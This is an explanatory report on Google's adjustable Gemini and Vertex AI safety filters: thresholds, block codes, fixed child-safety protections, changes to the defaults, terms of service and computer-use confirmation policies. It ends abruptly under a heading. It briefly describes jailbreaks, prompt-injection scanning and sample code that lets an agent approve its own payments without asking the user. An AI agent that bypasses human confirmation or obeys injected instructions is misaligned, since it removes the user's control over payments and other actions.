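# Google's adjustable safety filters in the Gemini API and Vertex AI

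## What can a developer adjust, and how does a threshold decide what is blocked?

Gemini is Google's family of AI models. Software companies build products on it by sending the models prompts and showing the responses to their own users. They mainly reach the models through the Gemini API, Google's programming interface for developers, or Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for business customers. In April 2026 Google turned Vertex AI into the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (Dooskin, 2026, *Securing the Agentic Era*), but much of Google's sample code still uses the old name. Google AI Studio is a web page where developers can try out a model and its settings before building anything.

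A product built on Gemini may fail to give an answer because of a technical problem, because the answer ran too long, or for safety reasons. There are three main safety causes. The first is an adjustable filter, a classifier separate from the Gemini model that scores text for one kind of harm and blocks it once the score reaches a level the developer has chosen. The second is a built-in protection, a block that Google applies regardless of the developer's settings, especially to protect children. The third is a model refusal, in which Gemini itself writes a reply declining the request.

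The safety settings control only the adjustable filters. Even with every filter off, the model sometimes refuses, because the filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior", according to Google's Vertex AI guide, *Safety and content filters*. When a filter blocks a response, it clears the text and sends no feedback to the model. Google's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes an advantage of this separation, which is that a jailbreak, a prompt written to get a model to break its rules, may work on Gemini but not on the classifier.

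Developers can usually tell a block by an adjustable filter, a block by a built-in protection and a refusal by the model apart by the code that comes back. On Vertex AI, an adjustable filter that stops a response returns the code SAFETY, while a built-in protection typically returns PROHIBITED_CONTENT. A refusal is a reply the model wrote and finished, so it should carry the code STOP, like any other finished answer, and changing a filter's threshold will not alter it.

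### The harm categories

Four harm categories have been in the system for a long time. In Google's *Safety settings*, the October 2026 guide to the Gemini API, they run as follows:

- Harassment: abusive or threatening content, or content meant to bully, torment or ridicule.
- Hate speech: content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. In its guide for app developers, Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, Google lists race, religion, disability, age and gender identity among them.
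- Sexually explicit: content that contains sexually explicit material. The Vertex AI definition is wider and takes in any reference to sexual acts "or other lewd content".
- Dangerous content: content that promotes, facilitates or enables dangerous activities.

The developer sets the threshold for each category separately. In Google's example, a studio writing video game dialogue might allow a lot of "dangerous" talk because of the nature of the game, and could keep a strict setting for hate speech.

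The 2026 documentation adds a fifth category, jailbreak, which covers prompts designed to get around the safety filters. It's an odd one out, since it concerns what a user is trying to do to the system and the other four concern what the text contains. On Vertex AI the jailbreak classifier is free and off until a developer gives it a threshold. (Some Google pages still list another category, civic integrity, for election-related content. Google now describes it as available only for certain models and regions.)

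### From the strictest threshold to OFF

The filter rates each piece of text as NEGLIGIBLE, LOW, MEDIUM or HIGH in every category. The block threshold is the rating at which blocking starts.

| Threshold | Name in Google AI Studio | What the filter blocks |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Block most | LOW, MEDIUM and HIGH |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Block some | MEDIUM and HIGH |
| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Block few | HIGH |
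| BLOCK_NONE | Block none (in the 2025 version) | Nothing, but ratings still come back |
| OFF | Off | Nothing, and no ratings come back |

The threshold names are easy to misread. "High" refers to the rating of the text, not the strictness of the filter, so BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH is the most permissive setting that still blocks anything.

On Vertex AI, Google ties each set of filters to a model version and doesn't update them after releasing that version. A company can therefore rely on a threshold it has tested until it moves to a newer model, where the same setting may behave differently and has to be tested again.

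### Probability and severity

On the Gemini API, a rating of HIGH means that the classifier has judged the text very likely to belong in the category, not that the text is very severe. Google gives the examples "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability of being unsafe, though many readers would find the second more severe. If the first were rated MEDIUM and the second LOW (invented ratings, as Google gives none), BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE would block the first and allow the second.

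The Gemini API blocks based on probability alone. Vertex AI gives each category a probability score and a severity score, both between 0 and 1, and sorts each score into one of the same four levels. The developer can choose between two blocking methods. The PROBABILITY method uses only the probability score. The SEVERITY method, Google's stated default, uses both scores and blocks if either one reaches the threshold. Its name is misleading because a high probability is enough to trigger a block even when the severity is low.

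Google's sample of a blocked Vertex AI response shows how this plays out. Dangerous content scored 0.95 for probability (HIGH) and 0.43 for severity (MEDIUM). Hate speech scored 0.11 for probability (NEGLIGIBLE) and 0.28 for severity (LOW). Harassment and sexually explicit content were NEGLIGIBLE on both scores, so no threshold would catch them. Applying Google's rules to those numbers gives the following:

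| Threshold for every category | Blocked under PROBABILITY | Blocked under SEVERITY |
|---|---|---|
| BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE | Dangerous content | Dangerous content and hate speech |
| BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE | Dangerous content | Dangerous content |
| BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH | Dangerous content | Dangerous content |
| BLOCK_NONE or OFF | Nothing | Nothing |

Both methods block the dangerous content at every active threshold because its probability is HIGH, even though its severity is only MEDIUM. They differ on the hate speech at the strictest setting, where its probability is too low to block it but its LOW severity is just enough.

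The difference doesn't change the outcome for this response, because dangerous content blocks it either way and one blocked category is enough to lose the whole text. It would matter if a developer had turned the dangerous content filter off, say for a crime-fiction tool, and kept hate speech at the strictest setting. The response would then get through under PROBABILITY but not under SEVERITY, and the developer may be puzzled to see a blocked response with a hate speech probability of NEGLIGIBLE.

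In *Vertex AI Responses Blocked Incorrectly*, a complaint on Google Cloud's community forum, a developer who had set all four categories to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro's responses were blocked at a probability of only MEDIUM. A HIGH severity score may explain this. The built-in protection for sensitive personal information may also explain it, since the application read scanned identity documents.

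Because of the either-score rule, the SEVERITY method never blocks less than the PROBABILITY method for the same scores. A developer who moves from the Gemini API to Vertex AI and keeps the same thresholds should expect the same amount of blocking or more. The Gemini API doesn't let developers choose a method; trying to set one throws an error, according to Google's reference for web apps.

Even on Vertex AI, the default method is unclear. Google's *Generate content with the Gemini API*, the reference for the same platform, states that the threshold applies to the probability score if the developer names no method, which contradicts the filter guide. The Google Cloud console, where customers can set thresholds by hand, uses only probability. Developers who care about the difference can avoid relying on the default by naming the method in every request.

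In the sample above, a severity score of 0.28 for hate speech counts as LOW, but in another of Google's samples, a severity score of 0.22 for harassment counts as MEDIUM. Either the cut-offs vary by category or the two samples come from different versions of the filter. In both cases, if a developer applied a rule like "reject anything over 0.3" to the raw scores, it would be stricter for some categories or versions than for others.

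### BLOCK_NONE and OFF

Neither BLOCK_NONE nor OFF blocks anything, and in *Difference between BLOCK_NONE and OFF in Gemini API SafetySettings?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a developer asked whether they differ in practice. According to Google's guide for app developers, BLOCK_NONE still runs the classifier and returns its ratings with the response, so the developer can apply their own rules, while OFF returns no ratings. On Vertex AI, for example, setting the jailbreak category to BLOCK_NONE switches its classifier on.

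The Gemini API and Vertex AI both return the category, the probability level and a flag for whether that category caused a block. Only Vertex AI adds numerical scores and the severity level. In the newest version of the Gemini API, the list of thresholds leaves out BLOCK_NONE and goes from "block few" to "off".

It is unclear whether OFF fully disables filtering for a single category, and whether it blocks less than "block none". Google's Vertex AI reference says OFF "switches off safety if all categories are turned OFF", which might mean that switching off one category does less than a developer expects. However, one of Google's examples sets sexually explicit content to OFF and the other three categories to active thresholds, and the guide for app developers treats OFF as complete for each category by itself. In *Why am i still seeing "Content blocked?*, a Gemini 3 Pro user asked why blocks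 continued with everything on "block none", and a reply that appears to come from Google's staff suggested trying OFF. That advice would achieve nothing if the two settings differed only in the ratings they return, but it may have been a troubleshooting guess. The same reply added that some underlying filters can't be turned off.

On Vertex AI, OFF is available to everyone and is the default for current models, but BLOCK_NONE is "a restricted field" that not all users can have on generally available models. *Trying to understand purpose and safeguards around safety settings* describes how the developer of a story game ran into this restriction. The sexual content filter was rating scenes of characters flirting as HIGH, so the developer had to remove the filter or drop romance from the game. According to the error message returned for a request with BLOCK_NONE, a customer could get approval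 by joining an allowlist through their Google account team or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. Another developer pointed out in *Gemini 1.5 Pro API blocking prompt help* that the approval rule applied only to Vertex AI and that developers using Google AI Studio could use BLOCK_NONE without approval.

The restriction on BLOCK_NONE now makes little sense as a safety measure, because OFF lets through everything that BLOCK_NONE would. The restriction only withholds the scores. Google's guide gives no reason for it, but I think it is probably left over from when the filters blocked by default and approval for BLOCK_NONE controlled who could remove them.

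### Moderating content with Gemini

Developers who use Gemini to moderate content are the most likely to want BLOCK_NONE. A social network, for example, might send the model each user's post along with the network's rules and ask whether the post breaks them. Google's *Gemini for safety filtering and content moderation* recommends asking for a structured answer (violation or no violation, and the type of harm) and turning Gemini's safety filters off so that they don't interfere.

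The posts that most need a verdict are full of slurs, threats and sexual content, and a model that explains its decision may well quote them. A filter would then block the explanation, most often for the worst posts. Scores without blocking avoid that loss. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, they also let a team remove the clear cases automatically, send borderline ones to a human reviewer, and change the dividing line later without rewriting the model's instructions.

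On Vertex AI, though, the scores are less useful for this job. Google says the adjustable content filters there work only on responses. According to Google's *GenerateContentResponse*, the technical reference for what Vertex AI returns, ratings for the prompt come back only when a content violation has stopped the model from answering. So if a hateful post goes in and the model answers "violation: yes, type: hate", the scores apply to that short answer, and the team learns almost nothing from them about the post. They're far more useful to a company that wants to screen what Gemini itself writes, for example in a companionship or storytelling app with its own rules. That is closer to the use Google has in mind when it recommends BLOCK_NONE to app developers.

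A company without approval can use BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH as a partial substitute. Google's samples show ratings for every category, including those that caused no block, so the company would still get scores and lose only text rated HIGH.

### What happens if the developer sets nothing

The default on the Gemini API is OFF for Gemini 2.5 and later models, which Google justifies by citing "the model's inherent safety". Earlier models had stricter defaults. The default on Vertex AI also appears to be OFF for newer models, but Google's documentation is inconsistent. The July 2026 version of Google's *Safety and content filters* still lists OFF as the default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onward, which matches the console's menu, but marks BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default in its instructions for sending requests directly over the web.

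OFF is almost certainly right for current models. A post on Google's cloud blog also describes the adjustable filters as off by default, and the other line looks like a remnant from older models. A developer who reads only the instructions for web requests would believe that a medium-strength filter was running when no adjustable filter was. Developers can avoid this uncertainty by setting all four thresholds explicitly.

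### What comes back after a block

The older interface, generateContent, returns a normal response even when something is blocked. If the system blocked the prompt, the response contains no answer, and the promptFeedback field gives the reason. If it blocked the model's answer, the text is missing, the finishReason field is set to SAFETY, and a list of ratings shows which category was responsible. Google's November 2025 guide to the Gemini API tells developers to check those ratings to find out what went wrong.

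When the newer Interactions API blocks an input or a response, the request fails with an HTTP 400 (bad request) error. The body of Google's sample error contains only a short code and a message. The code "safety" covers a block of either the input or the response. Three other codes, "jailbreak", "prohibited_content" and "blocklist", apply only to the input, and their messages begin with "Input blocked:". If the request is running as a background job, the job's status changes to "failed" and its list of errors includes the same code and message. In a streamed response, the error arrives as an event partway through.

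One advantage of the new design is that errors are harder to overlook than an empty text field. But the sample error doesn't include a harm category or scores, so a developer who sees "safety" can't tell whether to loosen the filter for harassment or the one for dangerous content. To find out, they would have to repeat the prompt in Google AI Studio and hold the pointer over the "Content blocked" message, which shows the category and its probability.

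## What stays blocked whatever the developer chooses?

Child safety is always among the built-in protections, but Google's descriptions of the rest differ from product to product.

In its guide to the Gemini API, Google promises to block only "core harms", and its one example is content that endangers child safety. Google used the same wording for the PaLM API, an earlier service. In its guide for Firebase, a set of tools for building mobile and web apps, Google more specifically lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons as harms that every Gemini model guards against. It separately lists two fixed filters, one for child sexual abuse material and other prohibited content, and one for sensitive personal information.

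Google lists CSAM and personally identifiable information as always blocked on Vertex AI. But a Google Cloud overview of safety tools on the same platform lists CSAM and copyrighted text, but not personal information.

These products may have much the same protections, since they offer the same family of models. The Firebase list may be longer because it includes both what Google trains its models to refuse and what a separate filter blocks. None of the block codes is specific to cyberattacks or weapons, so a company whose security tool requests attack code from Gemini can't tell from the documentation whether to expect a refusal written by the model or a PROHIBITED_CONTENT block.

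None of these lists includes hate speech, harassment or sexual content involving adults. If a developer turns off the adjustable filters, the main remaining technical obstacle to producing such content is the model's own tendency to refuse.

### Personal information and copied text

The personal information filter blocks responses that might expose data such as bank account numbers or national ID numbers. On Vertex AI it seems to act only on what the model writes, because Google lists the filter's code, SPII, as a reason for stopping a response but not for rejecting a prompt. Gemini could therefore accept a scanned passport but have its reply blocked for repeating the passport number, which would be a problem for banks, insurers and others who need to read such numbers off documents.

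A separate citation filter covers copied text and deals with copyright rather than harm. Google says Gemini is designed to limit how often it reproduces existing content at length, and that it cites a web page when it quotes from it extensively. A citation for code may name an open-source license, which the developer is responsible for complying with. In other cases, generation stops with the code RECITATION. Google's guide doesn't explain when copied text leads to a citation and when it stops generation.

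Google also explains RECITATION in several ways. Its technical reference for Vertex AI says that the text "may be a recitation from a source". Google Cloud's programming reference, *Class FinishReason (1.153.1)*, describes potential copyright violations. The *Troubleshooting guide* for the Gemini API says, more vaguely, that the output "may resemble certain data". These explanations are not equivalent, since a long quotation from an out-of-copyright poem is a recitation but not a copyright violation.

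In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, the maker of a legal assistant reported that the RECITATION filter kept cutting off answers about contracts, leases and court reports that the app's users had uploaded. One prompt contained about 255,000 tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The filter probably can't detect who has the right to a document, and a lease's standard clauses are likely to match text in many other leases online.

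### How little the codes tell a developer

| Code | Google's explanation | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| PROHIBITED_CONTENT | Prohibited content, "usually CSAM" | Which rule applied, and to which passage |
| SPII | The response may contain sensitive personal information | Which detail caused the block |
| RECITATION | The response may repeat an existing source | Whether there is a copyright problem |
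| OTHER | Any other reason | Almost everything |

A PROHIBITED_CONTENT block comes with less detail than a block by an adjustable filter. Google's sample response to a blocked prompt contains only the code and a token count, with no ratings. The response format has a field for a readable explanation, but the sample doesn't use it.

The developer gets the same code whether a user was looking for abuse material or wrote harmless text that the filter blocked by mistake, so it can be hard to decide whether to close the user's account or apologize.

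OTHER is even less informative. Google's explanations for it include an unsupported language, "other harmful content" and a possible breach of the terms of service. In *Receiving high volume of block_reason=&lt;BlockedReason.OTHER*, a developer who used Gemini 2.5 to extract names and dates from documents reported a growing number of these blocks, with no explanation. In another thread, *Gemini 1.5 flash prompt blocking*, someone who answered called OTHER "probably the most confusing reply" and said changing the safety settings doesn't resolve it.

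The newer Interactions API improves on this slightly. Google's *API errors* lists eleven codes for blocked generation, including a separate one for unsupported languages. But it also lists "content_blocked", which Google defines as a block for "an unspecified policy reason".

Google's documentation is also inconsistent about the new prohibited_content code. The safety guide describes it as a code for blocked inputs only, while the error reference lists it among the codes for blocked outputs. In practice, the "Input blocked:" label in the error message should show whether the code refers to the input or the output.

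### The image check on Claude

Google also sells access to Anthropic's Claude models through Vertex AI and adds its own child-safety check. According to Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, a classifier examines the images in requests to every Claude model on the platform and blocks requests with suspected CSAM. It doesn't examine prompt text or Claude's outputs. Anthropic's own filters, which come with the models, are separate.

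Developers could easily miss one of these blocks because Google returns the HTTP status code 200, which normally means success, and puts the reason for the block in the response body. One of Google's two samples also misspells that reason as "PROHIBTED_CONTENT". If the live service has the same misspelling, software that checks for the correct spelling won't recognize the block. For a streamed request, Google cancels the stream and sends a message with the correct spelling.

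### How image generation differs

The model refuses image requests as it does text requests, usually by explaining in words that it can't draw something. When a filter blocks a finished picture, the developer gets a code such as IMAGE_SAFETY or IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT. Google Cloud may also return an eight-digit support code, which is more helpful than anything developers get for text. It identifies one of 13 categories, such as child, celebrity or violence, and usually shows whether the prompt or the picture triggered the block. Not all of these categories are fixed, since the rules on showing children and faces depend partly on the developer's settings.

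Google can also override the adjustable filters to protect children. Its technical reference states that if Google detects a minor in an image made by Gemini 2.0, it replaces any threshold, in any harm category, that the developer has set too low. The filters could therefore block a mildly violent scene that includes a child but allow the same scene with only adults. A field in the response shows the replacement threshold.

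### Why Google fixes these limits

Google explains its use of non-adjustable filters most fully for child safety. Its *Progress update* (2025), a paper on AI and child sexual abuse, argues that these filters reduce the risk of its models generating abuse material. The paper also states that in 2024 Google reported more than 600 instances of apparent child sexual abuse material (CSAM) that users had uploaded as prompts to its generative AI products. The reports went to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such cases. Google found these files by hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known CSAM, so the count leaves out new material.

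*Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) counts more than 182,000 reports to NCMEC involving AI-generated content in 2025. That figure covers the whole industry and doesn't show how much of the content came from Gemini. In April 2024, Google publicly committed to principles from the child-safety organization Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human, which call for protections at every stage of an AI model's life (Jasper, 2024, *An update on our child safety efforts and commitments*).

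The law also sets CSAM apart from the adjustable categories. A moderation service may need a model to handle hate speech, and a novelist may need violent dialogue, but Google points out that CSAM is illegal. Google's *Report child sexual abuse imagery* includes computer-generated imagery in its definition of CSAM.

In the European Union, AI providers now have a more direct legal reason to keep safeguards on. The AI Act's ban on systems that generate CSAM took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers tools built for that purpose. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), it also covers other systems that lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards if generating such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that takes no significant technical modification.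 Fines for large companies can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

If Google let developers switch off the child-safety filter, it would find it much harder to argue that its safeguards were adequate. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises providers of image, video and audio models to prioritize classifiers on inputs and outputs. But the ban can't be the original reason for the fixed limit, because the PaLM API already had it.

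The legal argument is also weaker for text. Google defines CSAM as a visual depiction, yet it blocks written prompts and responses under a code it describes as "usually CSAM". The text filter probably enforces Google's own policy, which forbids generating content that "relates to child sexual abuse or exploitation" and isn't limited to images. That standard is broader and vaguer, and a classifier has to apply it to novels as well as abusive requests.

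Google's paper mentions the personal information filter in the same passage but gives no separate reason why developers can't adjust it. One likely reason is that a model could leak sensitive training data, which Google Cloud lists among the risks of deploying Gemini.

### Complaints about harmless text

Google acknowledges that its filters can block harmless content. In *Enhance Gemini model security with content filters and system instructions*, Ahmed and Iyer (2025) describe both the fixed and the adjustable filters on Vertex AI, then write that they "can occasionally produce false positives".

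In 2026 a developer was using the Gemini API to translate *Versatile Mage*, a published Chinese fantasy novel, into Ukrainian. In *Completely absurd "Prohibited Content" blocks on literal fiction translations*, the developer reported 20 blocks in a row, enough to hit the API's usage limits. The chapter is about a fire spirit that can switch between child and adult forms. The text calls the child form a "loli", an anime term for a young girl, and the adult form an "enticing belle". The developer said the chapter had no sexual content and blamed a filter that reacts to keywords and ignores context.

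The keyword theory is only a guess, because the code doesn't show what triggered the block. A classifier that evaluates the whole passage could also misclassify a character described as childlike in one sentence and alluring in the next, especially since "loli" often appears in sexualized material.

Another user in the thread, writing in Chinese, said the filter blocked passages from Japanese novels that were suitable for all ages. The scenes included a child too anxious to sleep in a new home, two children huddled under a blanket, and someone whose mouth was wet from eating a peach. If the descriptions are accurate, these blocks are harder to defend than the one involving the fire spirit. The user added that the filter used to cut a translation off partway but now removes the whole response, which leaves no clue to what triggered it.

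Context can't explain a 2025 case. In *Increasing 'PROHIBITED_CONTENT' Errors with gemini-2.5-pro Model*, pfc reported that Gemini had blocked "Slm", a Turkish abbreviation for "hello". Someone who appears to be on Google's staff replied that the word worked normally in both Google AI Studio and the Gemini API.

That failure to reproduce the block makes it unlikely that the word itself triggers the filter, but it doesn't show that pfc was mistaken. The errors had begun only two days earlier, replacing a run of empty responses, which suggests a temporary fault. Or pfc's application may have been sending other text with the greeting, such as standing instructions or earlier messages.

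In another 2025 thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations*, someone replied with the more general explanation that the system may block even mild phrases if it predicts a high likelihood of harm.

These reports don't establish an error rate. People complain when a filter blocks something harmless but rarely post when it works, and the posts don't give the total number of requests. Developers could get a better estimate for their own products by following Ahmed and Iyer's advice to test a configuration on separate sets of harmful and harmless text. A translation company, for example, could run several hundred innocent scenes involving children through the filter and count how many it blocks.

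Measuring how much abuse material the filter misses is much harder for outsiders, because collecting the test material could be a crime. Even Google limits its testing to what is "legally permissible". It developed over 19,000 adversarial prompts for child safety and evaluated more than 700,000 model responses in 2024, but those figures don't measure the number of mistakes.

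## How have Google's defaults and rules changed?

In mid-2024, Google's default settings applied a medium-strength filter in all four main harm categories, but the adjustable filters are off by default for current models. Google made this change model by model and later updated its terms of service to match.

### From "Block some" to "Off"

In its mid-2024 Gemini API guide, Google listed "Block some" as the default for every category, for both prompts and responses. Developers could already loosen the filters to BLOCK_NONE, but the guide didn't list OFF as a threshold.

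The default changed on September 24, 2024, when Google released new versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, with names ending in -002. *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced that Google would not apply the filters to these models by default, so that developers could choose the configuration that suited them. The developer and blogger Simon Willison called this "a welcome change".

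| Date | Default for the four main categories | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Block some | All |
| September 2024 | No filter applied | Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.5 Flash, -002 versions |
| Late 2025 | Block none | Newer stable models |
| Late 2025 | Block some | All other models |
| October 2026 | Off | Gemini 2.5 and later |

Under the late-2025 rule, a developer could test a preview model with a medium filter running, then launch on the stable version with no filter. The later move from "Block none" to "Off" changed whether ratings are returned, but not what gets blocked.

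Some developers probably lost their filters in 2024 without changing any code. Many apps request a model by an alias, a general name that Google can point at a newer version. Google (2026) records in its Gemini API changelog that it pointed "gemini-1.5-pro-latest" at the -002 version on the day of the release, and "gemini-1.5-flash" on November 21, 2024. An app that used either alias and set no thresholds would have gone from a medium filter to none when Google made the switch. Google didn't mention the new default in the changelog entries for those two days.

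Google has also changed how it explains its defaults. In 2024, Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick emphasized developer choice and wrote that the new models were better at following instructions "while balancing safety". They also reported fewer refusals, so Google was loosening the model and the default filters at the same time. In the current guide, Google attributes the default to "the model's inherent safety" and adds that the model's normal behavior covers most use cases.

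Google gives no figures in the guide to support its claim that the models are inherently safe. Google Cloud points to "comprehensive safety evaluations", including tests for bias and toxicity. But in the Vertex AI filter guide, Google warns that its models "can still generate harmful responses, especially when they're explicitly prompted". Both statements can be true if most users never ask for anything harmful. The default therefore makes more sense for a recipe app than for an open-ended chatbot, where some users will try to get harmful responses.

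Google gave developers nearly the same advice in 2024 and 2026, which was to adjust the settings only if their application consistently required it. In 2024 that advice helped to keep a medium filter in place, but now it discourages developers from adding one.

The Interactions API, which Google launched in December 2025, narrows the options further by omitting the BLOCK_NONE threshold. A developer who wants safety ratings without any blocking probably has to stay on the older generateContent interface or run a separate classifier.

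### The election filter

Google released a new filter for civic integrity on the same day it stopped applying the other filters by default. Developers had noticed the new category earlier. In a forum thread from August 28, 2024, *New safety category "civic integrity"?*, the user afirstenberg couldn't find it in Google AI Studio and asked for a picture.

Google defined the category as "election-related queries", which is a topic rather than a kind of harm. At a strict threshold, the filter could plausibly have blocked a question about where to vote. Google probably released it then because the US presidential election was six weeks away, but it gave no reason in the changelog.

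The category also had its own defaults. According to the late-2025 guide, Google set it to "Block none" for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite. For all other models, the default was "Block most", the strictest setting, but only in Google AI Studio. A developer testing an election question there could have seen a block that would not occur in the finished product.

Civic integrity is missing from the October 2026 list of categories for the Gemini API, and the changelog has no entry for its removal. A voter information service that wants such a filter may now have to build its own.

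### New model, new filter

Google ties the filters on Vertex AI to model versions, so a developer who sets every threshold explicitly can still get different results after moving to a new model.

In *Safety Settings not being applied correctly*, ChrisMICDUP, who makes an app that scores users' questions, described what looked like such a change. The developer set every category to BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH and sent a message with two obscenities and a threat to kill. With the -001 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a filter stopped the response and rated it HIGH for harassment and dangerous content. With -002, the same code and message produced ratings of NEGLIGIBLE for dangerous content and LOW for everything else. The new default can't explain the difference, because the developer had set the thresholds. Someone who replied on the forum attributed it to an updated filter.

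That's plausible, but it doesn't explain the developer's next report that abusive messages still got through with every category set to BLOCK_LOW_AND_ABOVE, and that the ratings varied from run to run. Perspective, a separate Google tool that scores text for toxicity, gave the developer's standard abusive phrase 98.8% every time, while Gemini once rated it NEGLIGIBLE in every category. A milder line about keeping "old white guys" out of a public swimming pool scored 50.2% on Perspective, but Gemini once blocked it and rated it HIGH for harassment.

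Another possibility is that the ratings applied to Gemini's reply, not the user's message. The developer's live app asked Gemini to score how engaging a question was and to return -5 if it was severely toxic. A reply of "-5" is harmless even if the question is vile. If the -001 version tended to repeat the abuse in its answers and -002 didn't, the ratings would differ even with an identical filter.

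Developers can't avoid retesting by staying on an old model, because Google retires old models. On the Gemini API, it shut down the Gemini 1.5 models in September 2025 and the Gemini 2.0 Flash models in June 2026. It released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026, deprecated it on October 8, and now automatically sends requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If filters on the Gemini API change with the model, as they can on Vertex AI, a redirect like this could change an app's filters without its developer doing anything.

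### The terms of service

In the March 2024 version of its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, Google told developers that they "should only lower safety settings if necessary and appropriate" for their use case. Google kept that sentence in May 2024 and in the version from May 20, 2025, eight months after it stopped applying the filters by default to its newest stable models.

In the current terms, effective March 23, 2026, Google replaced it with "You are responsible for determining the necessary and appropriate safety settings". Google's *Additional Terms of Service archive* (2025) lists three other versions after May 2025, dated September 25, October 7 and October 17, so the new wording may have first appeared in any of those or in a later version.

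The old sentence was written for developers who had a filter running and might want to weaken it. The filters are now off by default, so the main decision is whether to add one, and under the new sentence developers are responsible for making it.

Google left the next sentence unchanged throughout: applications with "less restrictive safety settings" may be subject to its review and approval. Google doesn't specify the baseline for this comparison. Any app that runs on a current model with untouched settings would qualify if the baseline were the mid-2024 default, but no app could if it were today's default, OFF, which is the least restrictive setting. Google also doesn't describe in the terms how a review would work.

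Google has also added monitoring to the terms. The May 2024 version had no clause about logging paying customers' prompts to look for misuse. By May 2025, Google was logging these customers' prompts and responses for a limited period to detect violations of its Prohibited Use Policy, and the 2026 version adds preventing violations as a purpose. Google may therefore still contact a developer who has switched off every adjustable filter.

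Since May 2025, Google has also added a clause limiting the Gemini API and Google AI Studio to developers building "for professional or business purposes, not for consumer use". The clause probably targets people who use Google AI Studio or their own API key as a personal chatbot. Someone who uses the API to translate novels only for their own reading would probably be breaking the rule. The clause can't be a ban on apps for the public, because the same terms set rules for making apps available to users.

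The age rule has stayed the same since at least March 2024. Developers must be 18 or older, and they may not use the API in a product that is "directed towards or is likely to be accessed by" people under 18. The words "likely to be accessed by" cover many products besides those made for children. They almost certainly cover a homework helper, and they might cover a fantasy game that is popular with teenagers. Google has some justification for leaving the filters off because every user is supposed to be an adult, but it relies on developers to keep minors out.

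These terms don't govern direct use of Google Cloud services, so companies that reach Gemini through Vertex AI have a separate contract.

### Safety policies for computer use

In June 2026, Google introduced a different kind of adjustable protection, which covers a model's actions. Developers can use Gemini's computer-use tool to build an agent that operates a browser, phone or desktop. The developer's software sends Gemini a screenshot, Gemini suggests an action such as a click, and the software carries it out and sends back a new screenshot. A safety system on Google's side can mark each suggested action as allowed, blocked or in need of the user's confirmation.

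Google's *Computer use* lists seven policies that help to decide when a user has to confirm:

| Policy | Actions it covers |
|---|---|
| FINANCIAL_TRANSACTIONS | Payments, retail checkout and regulated goods |
| SENSITIVE_DATA_MODIFICATION | Changes to health, financial or government records |
| COMMUNICATION_TOOL | Sending emails, chat messages or drafts |
| ACCOUNT_CREATION | Registering new accounts on websites |
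| DATA_MODIFICATION | Changing, sharing or deleting files |
| USER_CONSENT_MANAGEMENT | Cookie banners and privacy prompts |
| LEGAL_TERMS_AND_AGREEMENTS | Accepting terms of service or contracts |

Developers can turn off some policies by naming them in the disabled_safety_policies setting. In Google's example, an agent that archives old log files runs without the DATA_MODIFICATION policy, which might otherwise interrupt it constantly. The policies have no thresholds to choose from, and unlike the text filters, they are on by default.

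By contrast, Google leaves the tool's scan for prompt injection off by default. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions to the model in something it reads, such as a web page. If the developer turns the scan on, the tool can check screenshots for such instructions and stop the agent when it finds them.

Disabling a policy may not stop the interruptions. Tech Dev Notes' *Gemini Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Google's documentation, shows that on June 25, a day after the launch, Google added a note that the system may still send confirmation requests and that applications have to handle them. Under the current terms, developers may not "automatically bypass any requests for human confirmation", and they are solely responsible for what the agent does.

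Google's own sample code doesn't follow that rule. Its function for handling a confirmation request prints a message and returns "CONTINUE" without waiting for an answer. The function is clearly a placeholder and includes a comment with an instruction to prompt the user, but an agent that used it unchanged would approve its own payments.

### The Pentagon agreement

At least one customer appears to have negotiated its own terms. In April 2026, a source confirmed to Axios that the Pentagon had reached an agreement to use Google's model for "all lawful use" (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). The agreement covers classified settings.

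The part about filters comes from The Information, which broke the story. According to 9to5Google, the agreement requires Google to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, also wrote publicly that Google "commits to modify safety filters at government request". By contrast, OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms in its own Pentagon agreement, according to Axios.

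Google responded that it remains committed to the view that AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Google reportedly has no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

Any business customer can already turn off the four main adjustable filters, so the clause would add little if it covered only those. It would matter much more if it extended to the built-in protections or to what the model itself refuses, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Or it may mean only technical help with settings on a classified network. The published excerpts don't show which of these Google agreed to. The clause is unlikely to affect the block on child abuse material, since the agreement covers only lawful use.

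## Are the filters too strict or too loose?

Gemini may not answer even with every adjustable filter turned off, as the developer of an app for survivors of sexual violence found in May 2025. But with the filters off, safety depends mostly on the model, and a new model sometimes breaks Google's content rules more often than the previous one in the company's tests.

### The app for survivors

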